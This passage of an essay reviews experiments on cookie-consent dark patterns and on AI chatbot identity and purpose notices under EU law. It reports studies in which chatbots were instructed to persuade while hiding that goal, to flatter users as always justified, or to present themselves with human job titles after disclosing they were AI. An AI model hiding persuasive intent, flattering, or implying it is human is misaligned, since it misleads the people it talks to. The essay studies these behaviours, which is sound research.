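For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues used software to visit the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK in September 2019 and collected 680 consent banners built with the five most common banner tools. They tested each against three minimum conditions drawn from EU law. Visitors had to do something definite to consent, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could start out ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions. Half had no button for refusing everything, and about a third counted something like scrolling, or merely visiting the page, as consent. The true share of lawful banners was probably lower, since the software could not judge the wording or the colours.

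They then measured the effect of removing the "reject all" button from the first page. Forty people in the United States, most of them students, installed a browser extension that put consent pop-ups on the websites they visited. Each person answered 32 pop-ups in eight designs. Removing the button raised the share of acceptances by 22.0 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the page and by 23.1 points when it ran along the edge of the screen. People could still refuse on the second page, but 93% of the interactions never went past the first.

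Forty people is a small group, but larger experiments have since found the same effect. The effects look different in size, but they are similar relative to the number of people who would have refused if they had seen the button. I leave out one British experiment with 228 people, which found no clear effect, perhaps because almost everyone accepted regardless of the design.

| Experiment | Refused with the button visible | Refused with the button hidden | Refusals lost |
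|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, 40 people | 45% | 23% | about half |
| French experiment, 3,947 people | 17% | 4% | about three quarters |
| American experiment, 563 people, websites chosen by the researchers | 24% | 6% | about three quarters |
| The same people, ordinary browsing | 14% | 5% | about two thirds |

The French figures include people who customised their choice. So one extra click cuts refusals among a company's visitors by between half and three quarters. An AI notice seldom has a refusal button, but a chat window often has an equivalent, the option to speak to a person. If the insurer moves "Talk to an adviser" from the greeting into a menu, it should expect a similar drop in the number of customers who use that option, even if the sentence "You are interacting with an AI system" stays the same.

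Blocking the page made no difference to how many people accepted, but it did get more people to answer. Participants closed the tab without touching the pop-up 106 times when it was a banner and 28 times when it blocked the page. In *Okay whatever*, Habib, Li and colleagues (2022) tested 12 designs on 1,109 people in a mock online shop. They also favoured a design that blocks the page, together with a permanent button for changing one's mind later.

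### The same text with different buttons

The French experiment is the most useful of these for judging notices, because a regulator commissioned it and every banner carried the same main text. Bielova, Litvine and colleagues ran it in autumn 2022 with the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and the DITP, a government agency for reforming public services, and reported it in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (2024). Participants thought they were taking part in market research. They visited three invented shopping sites, where they had to answer a cookie banner before they could look up a fact about a product. On the first two sites, each person saw one of six banners. On the third, everyone saw the neutral banner, which had two identical buttons.

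| Banner on the first two sites | Refused or customised, first site | Refused or customised, third site (neutral banner) | Satisfied with their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 19% | 54% |
| Refusal only on a second page | 4% | 10% | 44% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | hardly changed | 55% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% | 58% |
| Buttons that name the consequence | 47% | 36% | 64% |
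| Traffic-light colours and symbols | 38% | 27% | 64% |

The buttons in the fifth row read "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked", so they added some information. The other designs added none, but refusals still ranged from 4% to 38%.

Highlighting "accept" had no effect, but highlighting "decline" doubled refusals. Bielova and colleagues think that people already accept by habit, so a brighter "accept" button changes little, while a brighter "decline" button is unusual enough to make them pause. Half of those who accepted said they did it out of habit. At the third site, consistent with this explanation, people who had seen two banners without a refusal button still refused less often when a fair banner appeared a few minutes later. The researchers measured this effect so soon after the exposure that it may fade. But if it lasts at all, the design of other companies'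 notices affects how people respond to the insurer's, however well the insurer designs it.

Another experiment tested the explanation separately from the buttons. Berens, Bohlender and colleagues (2024), in *Cookie disclaimers*, showed each of 521 people one of 40 banners that varied the look of the refusal option, its label, and the paragraph above it. Presenting refusal as a text link instead of a button had by far the largest effect, and the option's label mattered too. A paragraph recommending that people accept because the cookies would improve their internet experience made no significant difference compared with a neutral one. The researchers suggest that people either don't read the paragraph or don't take it into account. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but in both experiments the wording on the buttons had more effect than the explanatory paragraph.

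If that carries over to chatbots, the insurer's most important words may be the ones on the button that opens the chat. Customers who skip the greeting would still see "Chat with our AI", but if the button were labeled "Chat with Mia", they would have to read the greeting to learn that Mia is an AI.

### What people choose when nobody steers them

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) found that most people who accept cookies in the United States have not been tricked, contrary to what the French table might suggest. The researchers recruited 563 Chrome users and installed an extension that showed them one of six banners, chosen at random for each new website. Participants first visited 20 sites chosen by the researchers, then browsed as usual for a week. The extension passed their choices on to the real websites where it could, so the choices had consequences.

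With a banner that did not steer them, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% in ordinary browsing. The reason they gave most often was that they trusted the website. Hiding the refusal option removed most refusals, as the earlier table shows. Hiding "accept all" had an even bigger effect, cutting acceptances by 46 and 43 points, because many more people wanted that option. The colours and order of the buttons mattered far less, and putting "accept" at the top raised acceptances by at most 3.8 points.

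Banners also had a small cross for closing them, and in ordinary browsing 22% of responses to the neutral banner were clicks on that cross. When asked, 52.2% of participants thought closing the banner meant refusing cookies and 21.7% thought it meant accepting them. American websites usually treat it as accepting. Farronato and colleagues counted each closure according to what the person believed it did, and estimated that 30% had meant to refuse in both phases. In ordinary browsing only 14% had clicked "reject", so a company's click records would have shown about half of the estimated refusals.

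The researchers then estimated the dollar value of different rules. They fitted a model in which each person picks the option worth most to them after accounting for the effort it takes. They converted effort into dollars by multiplying the time it took by an hourly wage estimated from the person's income. The figures below are per person per week, and only the differences between rows are meaningful. The right-hand column covers the roughly 18% of users who strongly disliked tracking.

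| Arrangement | All users | Users who dislike tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal hidden, closing means accepting (usual in the US) | $2.03 | −$2.63 |
| All options visible, closing means refusing (EU norm) | $2.58 | $0.91 |
| All options visible, closing means accepting | $2.65 | −$0.12 |
| The same, and users know what closing does | $2.89 | $0.60 |
| One choice in the browser for all websites | $6.63 | $5.03 |

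The only change from the third row to the fourth is that people understand the cross, so the difference between the rows is the value of that information. It is worth 24 cents a week on average and 72 cents to people who dislike tracking. Getting rid of the banners is worth much more. People spent about seven seconds on each one, and Farronato and colleagues calculate that this would have to be cut to 0.64 seconds for banners to be as good for users as a single browser setting. A notice burdens everyone who sees it but mostly benefits the minority whose decision it changes.

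These figures deserve some caution because the model treats people's choices as evidence of what they want, except for a few mistakes that it corrects. A comprehension test might uncover other mistakes. When it sets up the model, the paper also reverses the two shares it gives elsewhere for what people believe about the cross. If the slip is only in the text, the figures don't change, but if it is in the calculation, the rows on banners would need to be recalculated.

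### What a consent rate says about comprehension

The French experiment shows why a consent rate can't measure comprehension. Visitors saw the same text on either a neutral banner or one with traffic-light colours, and one group refused more than twice as often as the other. That difference can't have come from one group learning more from the text.

A banner's refusal rate can also match the share of people who object to sharing data even if the wrong people are refusing. In the French survey, 31% of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way, and up to 48% either refused outright or wanted it to depend on the use. Bielova and colleagues' three privacy-leaning designs produced refusal rates of 34% to 47%, close to this range, which they take as a sign that those banners let people act on their preferences. That is plausible, but the totals alone can't confirm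 it. If 31 out of 100 visitors object to sharing data and 34 refuse, the 34 might include all the objectors, or they might be mostly people who don't mind and pressed the brighter button.

If a consent banner helps people act on their views, those who object to cookies should refuse them more often than those who don't. In a similar comparison by Farronato and colleagues, participants who said they valued privacy highly were only 7 percentage points more likely than the others to refuse all cookies. Either people's stated views are a poor guide to what they want on a given website, or the banners did little to help them act on those views.

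People's own impressions are not a reliable measure of whether a notice informed them. Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their answers and asked whether it matched their ideal settings. The paper counts 25 people as having answered differently from their ideal, although 11 of them had "somewhat agreed" that the two matched. The most common reason these 25 gave was the design of the pop-up. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants felt *more* in control of their data when the design made one of the options harder to reach. The design that informed customers least could therefore score best in a survey asking whether they felt informed.

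The two large experiments led to different conclusions about how much people know. Farronato and colleagues consider their participants reasonably well informed, since around 70% could name personalised advertising as a result of accepting cookies and fewer than 4% were unsure what cookies do. Bielova and colleagues asked about particular consequences. Only 48% knew that companies could sell the data, and 29% knew that companies could use it to adjust prices, while 15% believed that cookies could listen to what they said. The participants lived in different countries, but the difference in questions probably explains much of the gap. Most people can say roughly what a cookie is, but far fewer can name the consequences of accepting one, which are what should influence their decision.

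Companies with AI notices may be tempted to cite a similar number. If the insurer adds a "Got it" button under its notice and 98% of customers click it, the clicks would show that those customers wanted to start the chat, but the insurer could report that 98% confirmed they were talking to an AI.

### How European regulators responded

The General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. European authorities reacted to cookie banners by turning this vague standard into rules about particular features. Nouwens and colleagues describe two early steps, both from 2019. The Court of Justice of the EU held, in a case against the company Planet49, that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent and had not been under the older law either. The British regulator advised that a banner breaks the rules if it emphasises "agree" over "reject" or puts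 the refusal option in a "more information" section.

The CNIL went further in France. Its guidelines are not binding, and a company can comply with the law without following them. Its decisions in individual cases are binding, and Bielova and colleagues read the recent ones as requiring a way to refuse on the first page. The CNIL has fined several companies over banners that made refusing harder than accepting. In January 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted a common report on banners. Under that report, a refusal button is manifestly misleading if its text contrasts so little with the background that practically nobody can read it. This standard covers an extreme case, and the highlighted "accept" button in the French experiment would pass.

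In December 2024 the CNIL ordered several website publishers to change banners it considered misleading. CNIL's *Dark Patterns in Cookie Banners* (2024) repeats that refusing must be as easy as accepting, and adds that the law does not prescribe how to present the choice, so publishers may design their banners freely as long as they do not mislead. Article 50 of the AI Act takes the same approach, but authorities have had years to work out the limits for cookie banners. They still disagree on some points. Farronato and colleagues cite research showing that France and Luxembourg treat closing a banner as a refusal, while Italy and Sweden treat it as no decision.

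Most of these rules concern things an inspector can count or see, such as clicks, ticked boxes and the presence of a button. They deal much less with whether visitors understood the question. An inspector can find a missing button without study participants, and Nouwens and colleagues suggested that authorities use software like theirs to find offenders. An equivalent check for chatbots would confirm that the notice appears before the first message, but it would not detect a notice that the surrounding design obscures.

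Companies do not always follow rules that can be checked by counting, either. Berens and colleagues examined 376 of the most popular websites in Germany and found that only 17% made refusing cookies as easy as accepting them, without a visual nudge. More than 70% used cookies that were not strictly necessary even though the visitor had not agreed.

### The proposal for one choice in the browser

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, originally contained an Article 88b that would have let people set their cookie preferences once, in software such as a browser, and required websites to respect the signal. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, calls it the only proposal in the package not mainly meant to make life easier for companies. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate,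 removed it on 18 June 2026 after intensive lobbying. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*, reports that in September a coalition of 19 organisations asked for the article to be restored.

The Council's negotiating position, settled on 21 October, leaves out the browser rule but would reduce the number of banners in other ways. Websites could use some cookies without consent, including those that measure advertising matched to the page's content, and Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. None of this is law. As of early December 2026 the European Parliament had no position, and its political groups were far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives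 February 2027 as the likely date for a position, after which Parliament, Council and Commission would still have to agree on a text. The browser rule could return in those talks.

The idea would take control over how AI notices are presented away from the company. A website could send a signal that the visitor is chatting with an AI, and the browser could show the same notice in the same place on every site. Nobody has proposed this for Article 50, and it would not remove Mia's photograph.

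### Human-like speech after a disclosure

A company can choose the personality of the chatbot that gives a notice, as well as the buttons around it. In the largest test of this, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan worked with a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads to randomly assign 11,000 drivers to receive calls from different versions of its voice chatbot. The chatbot asked whether the driver still ran a certain route, described a load, and offered to have someone call back about the price.

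Some versions of the chatbot opened by telling the driver that the caller was the company's AI customer service. Some sounded more human, with interjections such as "mm-hmm" and "super!" and fillers such as "that, uh". One version did both. The figures, from the researchers' online appendix, are percentage-point changes compared with a plain-spoken chatbot that did not disclose that it was AI.

| Version of the call | Driver responded | Driver showed interest in the load |
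|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, plain speech | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| No disclosure, human-like speech | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Disclosure, human-like speech | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

About 85% of comparable drivers responded to the plain, undisclosed call, so the disclosure lost roughly one in eight of them. Adding human-like speech more than made up for this, so the company could disclose without getting fewer responses overall.

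The table also shows that disclosure reduced responses by 11.1 points with plain speech but by only 5.5 points with human-like speech (the difference between 7.3 and 1.8), even though the notice used the same sentence. A regulator studying how a notice works would therefore get different results depending on the voice that read it out.

The human-like voice may have kept some drivers from taking in the disclosure, or made them doubt it. Or the drivers may have understood it and not minded talking to a machine that was pleasant. The researchers measured only behaviour (whether drivers responded, how long they talked and whether they wanted the load), which doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Xu and colleagues favour an explanation based on trust, and found that drivers told the more human-like chatbots more about themselves. Asking drivers at the end of the call whom they had been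 speaking to would have shown whether they understood the disclosure.

The second reading is more favorable to the company, and it has some merit here. Showing interest didn't commit the driver to anything, since a person would discuss the price later. A driver who hung up after learning it was a chatbot may have missed a good load. As with Luo and colleagues' sales calls, the fall in responses after disclosure doesn't show that drivers were making better decisions.

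Although the opening disclosure was accurate, later lines in the appendix scripts weaken it in another way. After identifying itself as AI customer service and hearing the driver answer, the chatbot said "I am the dispatcher from Yunyou Logistics", which is a person's job. A few lines later it offered to have "the dispatcher" contact the driver, as though that were someone else. Anyone who had only half heard the opening would have had good reason to think that a human had come on the line.

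The platform adopted the human-like speech after seeing the results. Xu and colleagues checked 572 drivers who had received calls before and after the change, and responses were 6.8 points higher afterwards. There was no comparison group, so other changes in the business may have contributed. Still, the platform had learned how to reduce a notice's effect on responses without changing the notice, and it put that finding to use.

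### A chatbot called Sam

People can react to human cues even when they are not fooled. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues. Twenty-two adults chatted with two identical chatbots, which followed the same script, about topics such as their health, work and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam.

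Participants wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had told Sam more, and found the conversation more comforting. They also rated Sam as more capable of acting and feeling. Yet most suspected that both were chatbots. Laban concludes that the introduction itself changed their behaviour, regardless of what they believed.

This result is only suggestive, because the study had 22 participants and the conversations were short. The researchers also mention that participants may have been trying to do what they thought was expected of them. The effects were modest and not all in the same direction. Participants found D12 slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions to it, but they trusted neither more than the other. Silva Luna and colleagues also found mixed results for their warm chatbot, Kai.

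Sam's introduction was also a lie, which is a stronger cue than anything the insurer could lawfully use. Mia has a woman's name and face, but the notice beside them is true. Nobody in this experiment was clearly told that Sam was an AI, and most participants suspecting it is much weaker than all of them knowing it. The result does suggest that suspicion alone doesn't stop people from acting on the habits they have with other people. If so, telling customers that Mia is software may correct their belief but leave much of their behaviour unchanged.

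### Can a true notice sit beside a human face?

The Commission's guidelines seem to allow Mia's photograph next to a proper notice unless it risks deceiving people, so an inspector has to decide what kind of harm the photograph does.

Human-like design might stop customers from learning that they are talking to an AI. A customer who sees a smiling woman labelled "Mia, your AI assistant" could take her for an employee who works with AI tools. The notice would then have failed to inform the customer, and it would not be "clear and distinguishable" under any reading of that phrase. The remedy would be to change the picture or the wording until customers understand that Mia is an AI.

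Or the customer may know that Mia is software and still confide in her, feel rude about ending the chat, or give her advice the benefit of the doubt. In that case the notice has prevented impersonation but may not have calibrated the customer's trust. The guidelines name both aims, so the insurer and the inspector could each quote them in support.

A company can reasonably object that the law doesn't require its chatbot to sound like a machine. Conversation is easier with a system that speaks naturally, the drivers showed more interest in loads when it did, and people have long named ships and storms without mistaking them for humans. A ban on human-like design would take away something many users enjoy in order to protect a group whose size nobody has measured.

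Each cue can be judged by what it would mean if taken literally. The name Mia implies very little, and a drawing of a robot or a cartoon face implies nothing false. A photograph of a real woman implies that a particular person is in the chat, which is false. "I am the dispatcher" and "I'm your personal adviser" go further because they give the software a human job, and they come close to explicitly contradicting the notice. Hesitations such as "that, uh" are harder to judge. They may hide a delay while the system works out its answer, but a machine that reads from a script has no need to hesitate, and Xu and colleagues added them to make it seem human.

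On this view the insurer could keep the name but should replace the photograph and drop any human job title. The voice is harder to judge. A spoken notice lasts two seconds, while the human-sounding voice continues for the rest of the call, so a customer who missed the notice could go on thinking she is talking to a person. A convincingly human voice also makes the notice easier to forget, so a company that chooses one has good reason to repeat the notice more often than a company whose chatbot sounds like a machine.

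## What a notice that says only "this is AI" can change

Suppose the insurer drops Mia's photograph, prints "You are interacting with an AI system" in large type at the top of the chat and keeps it on screen throughout. This is about as good as an identity notice can get. Better wording and placement only help people take in the fact that a notice contains, so this notice's effect is roughly the most they could add to a worse one. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 put prominent, neutral notices like this on chatbots that the researchers had instructed to influence people. The notices made no detectable difference to the chatbots' influence in either experiment.

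### The same persuasive chatbot with different notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July, just before Article 50 took effect. Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The survey presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal.

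A random third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat, saying that their conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". Banners above and below the messages repeated this throughout. The remaining third saw the same card with a purpose notice added. This notice said that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, said that it had instructions to conceal this, and quoted those instructions. The researchers did not tell the chatbot which group each participant was in, so it could not adapt its arguments to the notice.

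| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position | Remembered the notice | Said they had talked to an AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points | 29.5% (there was none) | 98% |
| Identity notice | 13.1 points | 97.8% | 99% |
| Identity notice and purpose notice | 6.3 points | 79.1% (the purpose part) | 99% |

The identity notice did not reduce the chatbot's influence, while the purpose notice cut it roughly in half. The estimates showed a reduction from the purpose notice for all 60 policies.

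The identity notice used the official "AI generated" badge, which the Commission designed for AI-generated content such as deepfakes. The banner text also began with "AI-generated content", which is an odd label for a chatbot. But the card was explicit about the chatbot, and nearly everyone remembered it, so the experiment is a fair test of the idea behind Article 50(1), though not necessarily of any particular company's notice.

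### How the researchers showed that the label did almost nothing

A result that isn't statistically significant can't show that a label has no effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, which can show that an effect is smaller than a stated size. Before collecting data, they set that size at 3.7 points in either direction. They then tested whether the data ruled out a fall in persuasion of 3.7 points or more, and separately whether the data ruled out a rise that large. The result passes both tests if the 90% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) lies entirely between −3.7 and +3.7.

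After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the researchers estimated that the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well within the limits they had set in advance. People who saw the label also felt about as warm towards the chatbot as those who didn't, and found it about as manipulative, again within preset limits.

The limit of 3.7 points is rather generous, because a label that took 3.7 points off a shift of 12.6 would remove 29% of the chatbot's influence, which a regulator might welcome. The interval is more informative. It suggests that the label removed at most about two points, or a sixth of the influence. Better framing of the same fact could hardly have achieved more with these participants. A company could still have done harm by using the space around the notice to praise its chatbot.

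### What people already knew

The likely explanation, according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, is that the notice added little to what people already knew. In the group without a notice, 98% recognised that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The notice raised that share by about one percentage point and could not have raised it by more than two.

The label looks much more effective when judged by recall. Almost 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it, but 29.5% of the people who had not seen one also said they remembered one. Many of them had probably worked out that they were talking to an AI and assumed that somebody had told them. A company that reports how many customers remember its notice should therefore also report how many remember one when there is none. False recall was rarer for the purpose notice, with only 1.4% of the people who had seen just the label also remembering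 that they had read about the chatbot's intentions.

The average can still hide an effect on the few people who don't know they are talking to a machine. If 2 in 100 participants did not realise this, and the label protected them completely from the shift of 12.6 points, the average shift would fall by only 0.25 points, too little for this experiment to detect. At that rate, an insurer with 100,000 chats a year would have 2,000 customers who did not realise. The identity notice may be worth having for them, and it takes the other 98,000 about two seconds each to read.

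Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out limits in their design. They tested one model with one strong persuasion prompt, and they chose issues on which an earlier experiment had found people easy to persuade. That choice gave the label a persuasive effect to reduce, but weaker persuaders might give different results. Their participants were in the UK, which has no Article 50. Participants also had to complete two rounds of chat, while a real customer can close the window as soon as she reads "AI". As with the truck drivers in Xu and colleagues' experiment, an identity notice may affect who stays in a conversation more than it affects those who stay.

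### Where people cannot tell

Defenders of identity notices can object that such notices are least useful in a text chat in an online survey. People may not realise that a natural-sounding caller, or a social media account arguing with them about tax, is a machine. The European Commission counts AI hotlines, bots on social networks and emails written by AI agents among the cases that Article 50(1) covers. The Article also covers customer service that mixes AI replies with human ones, unless a person properly reviews and sends the AI's replies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that their results don't settle how useful labels are for content in feeds.

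The objection assumes that an identity notice will change people's responses if it tells them something new, but the evidence is mixed. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert, or to nobody. Without a label, 39% of readers thought a human had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, almost 95% believed AI had written it.

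The label greatly increased people's knowledge of the message's source, but it did not make the message less persuasive. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label changed this by an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label. Labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message. The label described the AI as an "expert", which may have offset some suspicion, and the participants answered in 2024, when people knew less about AI. But the result counts against the idea that identity labels fail only because people already know the source.

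Conversations have given similar results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each person held. They told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and what people were told about the chatbot made no significant difference. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in ways that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. The researchers conclude that the facts and arguments persuaded people.

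If that is right, the label has not obviously failed. A good argument against a conspiracy theory is equally good whoever makes it, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, so readers would have been wrong to dismiss those messages because of the label. An identity notice does not help people tell a sound argument from a misleading one.

A newer experiment did find that the chatbot's stated identity matters. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026) used a similar method on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI, and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points in the AI group and 13 points in the "human" group, although both groups talked to a chatbot with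 the same instructions. Participants also found the supposed human more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, which matters to them personally, and that attitudes to AI may have worsened since the earlier experiment.

Their estimate is probably too high. They left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and if those people were also harder to persuade, the rest of the "human" group would look more persuadable than it was. The study also compared people who were told the truth with people who were falsely told they were talking to a human. A company that leaves out its notice usually doesn't say who is talking, so requiring a notice would likely have a smaller effect than the difference between these two groups. The chatbot was debunking conspiracy theories, so the AI label made people less willing to accept a correction.

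Telling people on the telephone that the caller is AI does affect their behaviour, as the lost sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment show. In social media feeds, the labels that Wittenberg and colleagues put on misleading AI images lowered belief in the posts' claims. An image in a post is partly evidence that something happened, so learning that AI made it directly undermines the claim. An argument about student athletes doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

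The case for identity notices is therefore strongest where a company or a scammer profits from being taken for a person, or where people treat something as evidence because it seems to come from a person. It is weakest for a typed conversation with something called an AI assistant, which is what most company chatbots offer. Preventing impersonation is also worthwhile in itself, because people may object to confiding in a machine they took for a person, even if knowing it was a machine would not have changed the opinions they formed.

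### Warning people about a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues tested an identity notice alongside their warnings about flattery. They recruited 2,610 people who had been through a personal dispute, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and had each of them discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot had instructions to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner. Each of the others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat the whole time:

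- the identity notice "This chatbot is AI, not human";
- a notice that the chatbot is AI, with the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- the same text, plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the differences from the group without a banner in standard deviations. "Moral trust" covers qualities such as honesty rather than competence.

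| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief that one had been in the right | Intention to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity notice | less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Flattery warning | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Flattery warning and harms | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The identity notice had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings lowered moral trust by enough to move someone from the middle of the group without a banner to about its 43rd percentile. They also made people see the chatbot as slightly less objective and made them slightly less likely to return to it. But no banner had a significant effect on whether people thought they had been in the right or meant to apologise, the judgements the flattery was distorting.

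The warnings may still have helped a little. Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand that an improvement below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The confidence intervals for the two warnings reach 0.19 and 0.20 on people's belief that they were in the right, so the experiment cannot rule out a useful effect on that belief. The intervals for the identity notice reach 0.15 on the same belief and 0.14 on making amends, which comes closer to ruling out a useful effect.

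Even the strongest banner warned only that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong, when the researchers had instructed it to take everyone's side. Most people could read "may agree with you" and still believe that the chatbot agreed with them because they were right. The experiment did not include a purpose notice, which would have read something like "We have instructed this chatbot to treat your behaviour as justified, whatever you did".

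### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the success of their purpose notice with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people learn over time how advertisers, salespeople and campaigners try to influence them, and when they recognise such an attempt, they examine it more critically and resist it. On this theory, a notice works by giving people new information about intent. "This is AI" contains no information about intent, and a notice that a television advertisement is meant to sell something adds nothing new because people already know that.

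The participants' answers fit the theory. People who saw the purpose notice scored 0.71 points higher than those who saw only the identity notice on a seven-point scale of how far they had recognised the attempt to persuade them. They also reported arguing back more in their heads, and 15.5% wrote a disagreement in the chat, such as "not convinced", compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They weren't significantly angrier, which suggests that they were thinking about the arguments and not just taking offence. But the researchers asked these questions after measuring opinions, so the study can't show that recognising the attempt caused the resistance.

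The theory may also explain why the warnings about flattery did so little. A person who learns that a chatbot is meant to change her mind can defend her position by looking for holes in its argument, but someone it flatters already agrees with it and has nothing to argue against. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and none of the banners reduced those feelings.

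People can resist a chatbot's persuasion without knowing its particular aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with chatbots instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by about 48%, without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally. In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, which made no significant difference. With only 1,216 people split across three groups, that experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

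A general warning is practical because the same text fits every chatbot and the company has nothing to fill in. But customers would learn nothing from it about how Mia differs from an independent comparison service, and if they saw it on every website, they would probably soon stop reading it.

A notice can make AI less persuasive without improving people's judgement. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked ChatGPT to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed it to be truthful and to argue for the view most economists hold. Some participants first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message reduced the correction's effect by 28%, and those who read it wrote more and argued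 more. Democrats and Republicans got opposite accounts of the same chatbot, but their reactions did not differ significantly. So a notice about a chatbot's leanings can make people more resistant whether or not the notice is accurate.

### Purpose notices in a shop

The evidence on purpose notices is less encouraging for shoppers, such as the insurer's customers, than for people debating politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose an e-book to receive, after marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of people picked one, hardly more than by chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did.

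Another group used the same persuasive chatbot, but knew from the start that it would promote some products and saw the label "Sponsored" beside them. In this group, 55.5% still picked a sponsored book. This was not significantly different from the group without the notice, although the reported margins of error are compatible with a fall of up to about 12 points. People could also swap their book for a dollar, both before and after the researchers explained the whole set-up. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points after the explanation, and the drop was as large among people who had seen the notice as among those who hadn't. If the notice had informed people, the explanation should have changed fewer minds among those who saw it.

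Several differences could explain the gap between the two purpose notices. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people exactly what the chatbot would argue and quoted its instructions, while "Sponsored" describes a product, not the chatbot's behavior. The book buyers may also have had no firm preference to defend, or may not have minded an advertisement for a book they liked. The insurer's customers are probably somewhere in between. A customer who doesn't know which flood policy she wants resembles the book buyer, but a bad choice would cost her far more.

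These experiments also make persuasion more common than it is in ordinary use, because the researchers arrange for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people an AI assistant for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. In the group whose assistant was set up to argue, 40% of people never had a conversation in which it mentioned the policy. A purpose notice on a general assistant would have had little persuasion to prevent, at least on this subject. But Mia's customers come to talk about insurance, so the subject the insurer wants to influence them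 on comes up every time.

### The model of political advertising

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU already has a better model for persuasive chatbots in its rules on political advertising. These rules, which the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* lists as fully applicable since 10 October 2025, don't govern chatbots. Their stated aim is to help people understand when they are seeing a political advertisement, on whose behalf, and how and why it is targeting them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), each advertisement must come with:

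- a statement that it is a political advertisement;
- the name of its sponsor, and of whoever ultimately controls the sponsor;
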